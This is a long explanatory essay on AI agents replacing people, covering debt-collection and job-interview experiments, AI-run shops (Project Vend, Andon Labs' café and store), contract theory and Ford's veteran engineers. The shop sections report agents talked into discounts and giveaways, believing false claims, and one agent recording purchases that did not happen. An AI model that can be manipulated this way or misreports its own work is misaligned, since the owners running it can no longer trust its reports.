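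Younger people may never have a human adviser to leave. Adults under 45 will consult AI about money problems before a financial adviser, according to *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems* (Cawley, 2026). Jones cites research by Britain's financial regulator in which four in five investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI for help with investing. In *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed*, Cohen (2026) cites a poll by Gallup and the brokerage firm Edward Jones in which 18 per cent of American adults of all ages had sought financial guidance from AI in the past year.

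These people have no switching costs keeping them with a human adviser, so the adviser would have to be worth the extra fee from the start. Some may still hire one when they inherit money or approach retirement and have more to lose from a mistake. The surveys are too recent to show whether they will.

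## How people respond when an AI agent takes the human's place

Experiments can put an AI agent on the phone and measure what people do, rather than what they say about AI in surveys. Debt collection is a demanding test because the caller has to persuade someone to pay and often relies on a promise. The account manager does a little of this kind of persuading when she asks a client to settle an old bill or wait another week for parts.

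### Calls about overdue loans

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to online shoppers, most of them under 30. The company has used AI callers to collect overdue debts since 2018, and two of its rules for assigning those debts made it possible to compare AI callers with human ones.

Under one rule, AI callers kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal left to repay, while human callers took over larger ones by the sixth day after the due date. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is probably much like one who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the threshold should come from the callers, an approach economists call a regression discontinuity design. A month after the due date, the AI callers had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. The gap was still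 about 5 points after a year. The gap was largest among borrowers with poor credit scores, perhaps because those with good scores needed only a reminder.

The other comparison was a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month the company picked a random tenth of these debts and split them in two. Human callers handled one half from the first call, on day two. AI callers handled the other half until day five, and then humans took over.

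By day five, the human callers had collected about 50 per cent of the overdue money and the AI callers about 38 per cent. The gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30, so the human callers made up more than nine-tenths of the shortfall within a month. But a year later, borrowers who had first heard from an AI caller had still repaid about 1 per cent less of the initial late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Sixty per cent of borrowers who had dealt only with humans missed the next one, and the rate was 2.3 points higher among those the AI had called first.

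Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with a machine itself does lasting harm. They checked this by looking at borrowers who got a weak start from a human because the first call fell on a weekend or the caller was new. These borrowers soon caught up. But their initial shortfall was only 1.1 to 1.5 points, compared with about 9 for the AI callers on the first day. If lasting harm is proportional to the initial shortfall, a weak human start would leave a gap of roughly 0.1 points after a year, which would be very hard to detect. The harm may therefore come from any sufficiently bad first call, as the researchers acknowledge.

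AI callers are cheap, so a company might accept a lower repayment rate. After Choi and colleagues subtracted the human callers' pay, the AI did about as well as humans in the long run on the smallest debts. On larger debts, using the AI for the first few days still brought in slightly less than using humans throughout. Their calculation left out the costs of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers and of developing the AI.

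### Whether a promise to a machine counts for less

Human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. To compare them fairly, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered on day two. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human, but they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI they would pay.

Borrowers who promised to pay were also less likely to keep their word if they had promised an AI. By the end of the day, they were 20 percentage points less likely to have paid than those who had promised a human. Some people would have paid anyway, so it helps to compare borrowers who promised with those who spoke to the same kind of caller and didn't. Those who promised were 25 points more likely to pay that day when the caller was human, and 13 points more likely when it was an AI.

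Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding, perhaps because people don't think they owe machines anything or because breaking one's word is less embarrassing when no person is there to notice. Their figures fit this idea, but other things could have contributed:

- The AI sometimes recorded promises that nobody had made. When a research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as promises, 16 contained none. Correcting for errors at this rate would raise the 13 points to about 16, which is still well short of 25.
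- Human callers rang back sooner. They typically waited about an hour and a half after a promise, while the AI waited about three and a half hours. Human callers also earned more if the borrower paid.
- Borrowers decided for themselves whether to promise, and those who promised a human may have differed from those who promised a machine.

The human callers also had the advantage of calling more often, and later in the process they were more likely to ring a borrower's parents or colleagues. But neither the humans nor the AI made many such calls on day two, when the AI was already about 9 points behind, and the longer wait between the AI's calls explains less than 2 of those points. Most of the shortfall seems to have come from the conversations themselves. Part of the reason may be that borrowers felt less obliged when an AI called, but the experiment could not separate this from the AI's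 poor conversation.

### How far the result applies to current agents

The AI's conversation was very poor by current standards. These debts entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI callers sorted borrowers' answers into seven types and replied from a script, in a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. If a borrower shouted or complained about the calls, the AI had no suitable reply and ended the conversation. Its average call lasted 28 seconds.

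Current voice agents use large language models and can respond to almost anything a borrower says, so they would probably handle a complicated excuse much better. The 12-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how they would perform. It is less clear that they would create a stronger sense of obligation. The company upgraded its AI five times during the study, and the biggest improvement raised collections over the first five days by 3 points but did not measurably reduce the long-term harm.

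An AI agent that speaks fluently can still bargain poorly. In *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models tended to concede too much compared with human negotiators, and proposed a system to correct this.

A more natural voice might help too. In Laudenbach and Siegel's *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025), late borrowers who spoke to a bank agent were more likely to settle their debts than those who didn't, and the likeability of the agent's voice affected payment. Machines can now have pleasant voices, which would help if borrowers respond to the voice itself. If they respond to believing that a person is speaking, a better voice would help only while they mistook it for a human's. Choi and colleagues add that once people can no longer tell machines from humans, they may assume every caller is a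 machine and cooperate less with human callers too.

### Job interviews with an AI voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found a very different result with a newer voice agent in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent used a large language model and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

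The company's recruiters mostly expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. Yet more of the people it interviewed got jobs and stayed in them:

| Share of all applicants who… | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI seems to have done better partly because it was more consistent. It covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave those applicants higher scores, so they may have been more lenient. But if they had lowered their standards, more of the new employees should have left early, and that didn't happen. A later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the new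 employees' productivity. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the productivity records do not cover everyone.

Few applicants objected to the AI. About 5 per cent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical faults disrupted the interviews of another 7 per cent. In a follow-up survey, applicants found the AI less natural than a human but were just as willing to recommend the company to a friend. Only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so unhappy applicants may be missing from it. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

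When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent picked the AI, though not necessarily because they preferred its company. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian mentions that the AI is always available, and people applying for several jobs may have wanted the earliest interview. Applicants with lower test scores were also more likely to choose the AI, perhaps because they expected a person to judge them more harshly.

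The AI saved the company less work than these results might suggest. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one led by a human. The AI also had the easier part of the relationship, because the applicants wanted a job and a person still decided whether to offer them one.

### When people would rather not face a person

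A machine can be easier to talk to about something embarrassing. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (*AI in Debt Collection*, 2026) had 3,514 people in 11 European countries read the script of a phone call in which someone behind on a payment arranged to pay in instalments. Half read a version with a human debt collector, and the other half read a version with an AI.

The researchers estimated that 19 per cent of people would feel stigmatised by the human and 11 per cent by the AI. Readers trusted the information equally in both versions. They rated the human as more empathetic and slightly fairer, and were a little more willing to do something for the human in return, such as write a review.

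Participants were reacting to a story; they did not have to pay anything and did not need to have been in debt. According to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*, the scripts also had the caller wait ten minutes for the human but only ten seconds for the AI. That difference could account for the AI's better efficiency score, but it is unlikely to explain why participants felt less judged. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a company that uses AI to collect debts.

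The European result may help explain the Chinese one. If borrowers pay partly to avoid feeling ashamed in front of another person, a caller who makes them feel less judged will collect less. This remains a guess, because no experiment has yet measured both shame and repayment in the same calls.

Fear of judgement also affects whom people confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63 and 76 per cent chose the AI, depending on the study. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive but more judgemental, and both expectations strongly predicted their choice.

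In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with a human or an AI, regardless of which they had chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the chat much more highly than people who talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI found it about as empathetic and enjoyable as others found the human listeners. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference was in how people received them.

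A single chat also changed people's preferences. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI in future, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred even among people who had originally asked for a human. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Their preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only if the conversations were personal.

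The human listeners were other participants in the study, not friends or therapists, so the AI had a low standard to meet. Still, the results suggest that a stated preference for a human can be weaker than it sounds. Some people who say they want a person have never tried an AI, and a client whose supplier switches to an AI agent will have to try one.

### Whether buyers pay more for a human

Imas's argument that some work will stay human depends on buyers valuing the same thing less if a machine provides it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *Creative destruction* with simple computer games. Human designers started from a plain version of a game such as Tetris and gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, trying the game between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one set of instructions and never saw the result.

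Other participants then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. A randomly drawn price determined whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by human designers. Participants also offered more for the AI's games than for those by professionals in creative industries, but the difference was smaller.

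To test whether buyers cared who designed a game, the researchers told some of them who the designer was and left the others to guess. Across the studies, uninformed buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones, and informed buyers offered 6.0 cents more. Both groups chose from the same kinds of games, so the 0.8-cent difference estimates how much buyers valued having a human designer, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Also telling buyers that their money would go to the designer made no difference. The uninformed buyers' guesses about who designed the games were no better than chance.

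This is evidence against a general willingness to pay for human work, but the human part of these games was small. An AI had written the code for all of them, and buyers never met the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might respond differently to a designer they knew. A game that lasts a minute is also weak evidence about services such as nursing and teaching, where the buyer spends time with the person providing them.

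### What happens when people know it is an AI

Disclosing that an agent was an AI made no difference to the price of a game, but it greatly reduced the success of sales calls in a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues describe. AI callers were as good as proficient salespeople at persuading borrowers to renew a loan on attractive terms. When the AI disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80 per cent, and customers thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

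Both the technology and people's experience of it have changed a great deal since then. In the Philippine interviews, the AI disclosed its identity immediately and only one applicant in 20 refused to go on. But those applicants had asked for an interview, whereas a sales call is an interruption, and people may welcome an excuse to end it. The two experiments can't show how much of the difference in people's responses comes from greater familiarity with AI and how much from the purpose of the call.

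An AI label can sometimes even help. In *When is AI Superior to Human?*, Ma, Tan and colleagues (2025) varied the text messages that a service platform sent to customers who were late paying. Repayment was highest when the sender was labelled as an AI and the message included information that did not identify the customer personally. Ma and colleagues think such a message may feel less intrusive but still put some pressure on the customer. Unlike the callers in China, the sender did not have to hold a conversation or obtain a promise.

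### What separates the good results from the bad

The Chinese debt calls differed from the more successful uses of AI in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What people had to do | Risk of shame | Technology | How the AI compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | Pay an overdue debt | High | Scripted calls, 2021–22 | Worse |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Answer questions to get a job | Some | Language model with a voice, 2025 | Slightly better |
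| Shi and colleagues | Talk about an emotional experience | High | GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 | Better for those who chose it |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Pay for a game they wanted | Low | Claude models, 2026 | Better |

Cost may help explain why people respond badly to some requests from an AI, but it can't be the whole explanation. The late-paying customers in Ma and colleagues' experiment responded best to a message from an AI, even though they were being asked to give up money. In the 2019 experiment, disclosing that the caller was an AI made the call far less effective, although the loan renewal was an attractive offer.

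Shame fits more of the results, provided we consider whom it helps. People with something embarrassing to discuss often prefer a listener who can't think less of them. Debt collectors, however, benefit from a borrower's discomfort because it helps get the debt paid. An AI agent should therefore do well where embarrassment keeps people from asking for help, and less well where a firm relies on embarrassment to make people keep their word.

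The other strong explanation is the quality of the AI, and the experiments can't rule it out. Of the four experiments in the table, the only one in which the AI did worse also used the oldest technology. But age alone isn't conclusive, because the even older callers in the 2019 experiment matched proficient salespeople as long as they did not disclose that they were AI. The most useful test would be to repeat the Chinese experiment with a current voice agent that discloses that it is AI. If the gap in repayment disappeared, the old callers were probably just bad at conversation. If borrowers still broke their promises more often to a fluent AI than to a person, it would be much more convincing that they feel less obligation to a machine.

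This suggests that the account manager's clients would accept an AI agent more readily when they need something from it, such as advice on a part, than when it makes requests of them. But even her requests for payment differ from those in China, because a purchasing agent who is late with a bill owes his employer's money, not his own, and may feel little shame whether a person or an AI agent calls.

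Repeated contact is harder to assess because none of these experiments used an AI agent to replace someone the other person already knew. The Chinese lender usually moved an unpaid debt to a different caller each day in the early stages, and the recruiters and listeners were also strangers. Four days of calls from a bad machine affected borrowers for a year, while a month of personal conversations with a good one made people want more of them, so repeated contact can evidently help or hurt. But a client who has dealt with the same account manager for ten years would compare the AI agent with her rather than with a stranger.

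## Can an AI agent keep an unwritten agreement?

When bearings run short, the account manager's old clients expect her to look after them, although their contracts don't require it. They would expect the same of an AI agent that took over her accounts. Such an unwritten agreement holds only if each side gains more from continuing the relationship than from breaking its word. For that, each party must remember past dealings, be recognisable as the same party next time, have something to lose, and have discretion to depart from the written terms. People in business usually meet all four conditions without trying, but an AI agent may not, and the firm that runs it then has to provide whatever is missing.

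### Memory, identity, stakes and discretion

A client who accepted substitute parts last year to help the firm will expect priority this year. A language model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless its developers give it somewhere to keep records. It can also work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. So the firm has to provide the records, and the agent has to look up the right ones at the right moment. A good system could do better than a person, who may forget a favour from 2019. But *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that an agent might also gain by not storing something. For example, it would have no reason to return a favour it had no record of.

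Identity is harder. The client knows the account manager by her voice, but a firm can run a hundred copies of an agent at once, and a competitor can rent the same model. Hadfield and Koh note that human identity is partly a legal invention too. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could collect taxes, and companies have to register before they can sue anyone. AI agents have no equivalent yet, and Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to create one:

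- The law could tie each agent to a registered person or company that answers for everything it does. However, courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and an owner whose only instruction was to go and make $1 million may have foreseen very little.
- The law could make the agent a legal person, as it did with corporations. The agent could then sue and be sued, but it would need assets of its own for a court to seize.

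When courts won't enforce an unwritten agreement, the parties rely on reputation, and a reputation has to belong to somebody. For now, the client's best option is to treat the supplier as the other party, whichever agent replies.

The supplier is also the one with something to lose. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people want money for themselves, whereas AI agents pursue it only if someone programs them to. Hadfield and Koh add that developers tend to train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. An agent that aimed only to maximise this month's sales would sell the old client's pallet for an extra 100, even if that cost the firm future business worth 190. The firm can give the agent a better goal, but the client can't easily check that the firm has done so.

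Software agents might be able to cooperate even if they will never interact again. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical result about two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma only once but can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and cheats any other program. Neither owner can then gain by substituting a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the change and cheat too. The account manager's clients couldn't rely on this, though. Nobody can yet read a large language model's billions of weights and predict what it will do, and the firm could replace the model after a client had inspected it.

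Only the firm can give an AI agent discretion, and without it the agent can't promise a client anything beyond the price list. The agent also has to use that discretion selectively. If a client who pays late gets the same favours as one who pays on time, clients have no reason to keep their side of the agreement.

The agent must also work out what the other side thinks they agreed. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but did badly at "Battle of the Sexes", a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing it. A client and a supplier can differ in the same way over what "look after us in a shortage" means. The experiment used models that are now old, so newer ones may do better.

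### When the firm changes the model

Developers release new models every few months, and a firm will usually want the better one. The records carry over, but a new model may interpret them differently. A note to "look after this client" could lead one model to reserve stock and another to send a polite warning. The agent's name and telephone number may stay the same, so the client might not know about the change until the next shortage. The firm has as much to lose as before, but its past conduct is now a weaker guide to what its agent will do.

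In the earlier example, the firm's future business with its old client was worth 190, compared with a temptation of 100. Suppose the firm changes models twice a year, and each change has a 1 per cent chance of ending the understanding. The understanding then has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the year, which lowers the weight on next year from 0.95 to about 0.93 and the value of the future business to about 135. The firm still keeps its word. If each change has a 20 per cent chance of ending the understanding, the future business is worth only about 16, and the firm sells to the rival. The break-even point is a risk of about 2 per cent per change.

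That is a demanding standard, but human relationships face a similar risk. With a one in ten chance each year that the account manager or her counterpart would change jobs, the same future was worth only 59. AI agents don't retire or join competitors, and before switching models, a firm could run old requests through the new one to check that it would grant the same favours to the same clients. If the firm did this well, its unwritten agreements might outlast those that depend on one employee.

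### A shopkeeper that anyone could talk round

In early 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether an AI agent could run a small business over a long period without people stepping in. They put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

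Claudius had plenty of discretion and used it badly. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and others used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

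Claudius's memory was also unreliable. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. A supplier would have struggled to know which agreements it had really made. Customers had no reason to build goodwill with it, since anyone could get a discount by asking.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better and expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic had moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had also given Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, and made sure it could always see what it had paid for each item.

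Another addition was an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved. But while it refused more than 100 requests for leniency, it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started to make money despite its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

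Anthropic gives more credit to procedures, such as having Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Better instructions also helped, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

The success of the procedures is only modest evidence that an AI agent could keep an unwritten agreement, because procedures work partly by removing discretion. If the account manager had to follow a checklist for every favour, she would give fewer foolish discounts, but her clients would stop counting on her for help in a shortage.

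Claudius also remained easy to deceive about what other people had agreed. During a vote on a name for the AI manager, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had voted the same way. Claudius believed the claim, and went on to announce that a member of staff was now the chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters, in their own test, manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

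### Shops and cafés in 2026

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the vending machine much better than AI, though he admitted that AI does less well as a business becomes more complicated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Journalists at *Fortune* tested a newer agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it was harder to fool than Claudius had been. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ended up ordering everything the night before.

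Memory has also been a problem in the two larger businesses that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. At a café in Stockholm, Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs staff member quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) explained that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026).

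The other business is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Petersson thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. As with Claudius's discounts, the agent's treatment of people depended too little on their behavior.

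Andon Labs is legally and financially responsible for the store's success or failure, although Luna told Sherwood News that it "is on me". The company signed a three-year lease, provided $100,000 and employs the staff, and its people reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out.

Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling the shop's dealings with suppliers while human attendants greet the customers. In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna gives examples of its decisions, including ordering greeting cards and agreeing to sell art on consignment, which means the shop pays for the art only once it sells. An artist who accepts such a deal has to trust that the shop will pay. But the money belongs to Andon Labs, so the artist may be trusting the company rather than the agent.

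Neither business has been a commercial success. Andon Market had made no profit by August. By May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. By November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as it took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

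A human manager might have failed as well. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market Andon Labs. Profit is also a poor measure of whether an agent can keep an unwritten agreement. A better test would be whether a supplier set scarce stock aside for Luna because Luna had treated it well.

### If AI could write everything down

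AI might instead make unwritten agreements less necessary. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) argues that people leave gaps in contracts partly because it takes a lot of work to think through everything that might happen. *AI and the law* (2024) gives the example of a man buying a used van. He can pay a lawyer to write a detailed contract, or save that money and risk a dispute over whatever the contract leaves out. If AI could foresee hundreds of problems and draft a clause for each at almost no cost, he would probably choose the detailed contract.

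In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) explain why contracts could stay vague even then. They distinguish the front-end costs of foreseeing problems and drafting terms from the back-end costs of gathering evidence of what happened. In their model, a buyer can punish a supplier only by proving that the supplier broke the contract. The best contract sorts the possibilities into a limited number of categories if there are any front-end costs, however small, but distinguishes every possibility if there are only back-end costs, however large.

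For example, a clause on late deliveries could set one payment for all delays, or divide delays into bands with a different payment for each. A band of width *t* could then be split in half.

- **The benefit is proportional to *t*³.** With a single payment for the whole band, the payment in a typical case is wrong by an amount proportional to *t*. Small errors around the ideal payment do little harm, so the loss per case is proportional to *t*². The number of cases in the band is proportional to *t*, which makes the total loss proportional to *t*³.
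- **The cost is proportional to *t*².** The contract has to distinguish every delay in the upper half from every delay in the lower half, and the number of such pairs is proportional to *t*².

The benefit of splitting a band therefore shrinks faster than the cost as bands get narrower. Suppose the full range of delays has a width of 1, and splitting a band of width *t* brings a benefit of 60*t*³ and costs 6*t*². Splitting is worthwhile only while *t* is above 0.1. If the parties start with one band and keep halving, they stop at 16 bands. If AI cuts the cost by 90%, splitting is worthwhile down to a width of 0.01, and they stop at 128. The contract becomes eight times as detailed but still has gaps, as it would at any drafting cost above zero.

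Back-end costs don't have this effect because the parties pay only to prove what happened, not to prepare for everything that might have happened. In the model, contracts worth very different amounts can also be equally vague, which could explain why even billion-dollar deals contain phrases such as "best efforts".

In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, a commentary on the paper, Rinehart (2025) reasons that cheaper drafting should make contracts more complete, but he also sees obstacles. There may be too many possibilities for even a computer to specify, and courts may not accept an AI agent's logs as proof. Every US state also bars people who aren't lawyers from drafting legal documents for others, and Rinehart thinks this would cover an AI agent that negotiates with a supplier. The drafting restriction looks like the least serious obstacle for a company whose own lawyers could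 approve the agent's drafts.

Project Vend shows why a lawyer might still be useful. When an employee proposed buying onions in January at a price fixed in advance, the AI agent Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, but neither Seymour Cash nor the other AI agent caught the problem until another employee pointed it out.

Cheaper written contracts would also affect the remaining unwritten agreements. A good contract to fall back on, like any better alternative, would lower the value of the relationship, perhaps to the 76 in the earlier example, which was less than the temptation of 100. But a contract can also reduce the temptation. If it required the firm to pay the old client 60 for selling a reserved pallet to someone else, the firm would gain only 40 from the sale, less than the 76 the relationship is worth, so it would keep its word.

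A written clause can support an unwritten agreement even if no one enforces the clause. Iossa and Spagnolo show in *Contracts as Threats* that it can make sense for a contract to require something costly and pointless that a court could check, and for the client not to insist on it. For instance, a client might reserve the right to demand a full stock report every week, but use it only if the supplier stopped providing the kind of care that no court could check. AI would make such clauses cheaper to write.

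### What would stay unwritten

The account manager's promises differ in how much of them a contract could replace:

| What the client wants | What a detailed contract could cover | What would stay unwritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery on time | A payment for each length of delay | Very little |
| Priority in a shortage | A reserved amount of stock at an agreed price | Who gets what once the reserve runs out |
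| Honest advice on parts | A duty to record each recommendation and the reasons for it | Whether the adviser kept a doubt to herself |
| Patience in a bad month | A fixed number of extra days to pay | Whether the client really needs them |
| Help with a problem nobody foresaw | A duty to use "best efforts" | How much effort is enough |

Advice is hard to cover in a written contract because it is difficult to prove that an account manager gave less than her best. In Corrao and colleagues' model, a client needs evidence of what the supplier did to establish a breach; showing that it lost money is not enough. AI could make some of this evidence easier to gather. If the firm recorded every call, software could search thousands of them for a warning that the account manager should have passed on, though it would not find a doubt that she never mentioned.

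*Strategic Innovation Through Outsourcing* (2022) reviews research on contracts for innovative work, where neither side knows at the start what it will need. Some studies suggest that detailed contracts help, while others find that they leave the supplier less room to respond when technology or the task changes. Adding clauses will therefore not necessarily improve such agreements, even if it costs nothing.

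Some of the businessmen in Macaulay's study objected that a detailed contract signals distrust. AI could at least weaken this objection, since a long contract would no longer signal much if software drafted one for every deal.

Patience with late payment may be the hardest part of an unwritten agreement to write down. If a contract gives every client ten extra days to pay, clients can take them even when they aren't in trouble, much as Anthropic's employees used Claudius's discount codes. The account manager can instead give extra time to a client who has always paid promptly and refuse one who is taking advantage of her. An AI agent could do the same only if its firm gave it that discretion and it could tell the two clients apart.

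## What employers found after replacing experienced staff

Ford and the Swedish payments company Klarna both introduced AI into work that people had been doing, and later recruited people for some of that work. A firm can have several reasons to hire people again, and some have little to do with what AI can learn, though journalists often cite these two companies as proof that AI can't replace experienced staff.

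### What Ford automated

In January 2024, Ford began using the MAIVS system in its factories. According to MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* (2025), smartphones on 3D-printed stands photograph each vehicle, and software checks that workers have fitted the right parts. Ford added a second system, AiTriz, that December. AiTriz uses live video, which helps when a worker walks in front of the camera, and can spot deviations of a millimetre. The systems look for mistakes such as the wrong interior trim or a loose electrical connection. Before AiTriz, Ford found many electrical faults only at the final inspection, and repairing them often meant removing seats or floor mats.

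Ford has kept these cameras and added more. By June 2026 it had over 1,000 of them in 33 plants (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). When the software detects a problem, it alerts a worker, who fixes the fault before the part moves down the line.

The disappointment seems to have come mainly at an earlier stage, when engineers decide how to build a car. Charles Poon, Ford's head of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had expected good quality from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements". Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the automated quality systems were not delivering, according to Quartz. Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026) describes an interview in which Poon said that many experienced engineers had left before anyone passed their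 knowledge on to the AI.

A design requirement sets out what a part must do, but it may omit how a similar part failed ten years ago, which an experienced engineer would remember. Cameras on the assembly line wouldn't supply that knowledge either, because they can show that a worker has plugged in a connector but not that the connector will last.

In their published remarks, the executives don't identify a particular defect that the AI missed, so it is hard to tell whether the engineers couldn't have put their know-how into words or nobody had asked them to before they left.

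### What the veteran engineers do

Ford's veterans work outside the daily production schedule. They run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for ways a part could fail before the design reaches a factory. They also mentor younger engineers and improve the AI tools, partly by changing how the company collects the data the tools rely on. Quartz reports that the reworked tools can flag defects before components reach the assembly line.

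Ford is therefore passing on the veteran engineers' know-how to both people and machines. It describes their role as teaching the next generation. Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, concludes that the veterans are temporary and are training their own replacements. He could turn out to be right, but he cites no plan to let them go.

In a statement that Rosenholtz quotes, Ford said it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Some were former employees and others came from suppliers, but Ford has not said how many came from each group. Many headlines said that Ford had "rehired 350" engineers, which overstates what happened because the engineers it promoted had never left. In its own account of its quality improvements, Ford (2026) mentions only "roughly 300" veteran hires.

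Other outlets also simplified the story as they repeated it. An AI-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), describes Ford as replacing its engineers with AI and then rehiring 350 of them. But Ford added the veterans over the three years to June 2026, so it probably started adding them before it introduced either camera system. It was still expanding its use of AI in 2025, when Galhotra told investors about 900 AI cameras in its plants, according to AfroTech.

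### Why the know-how had left

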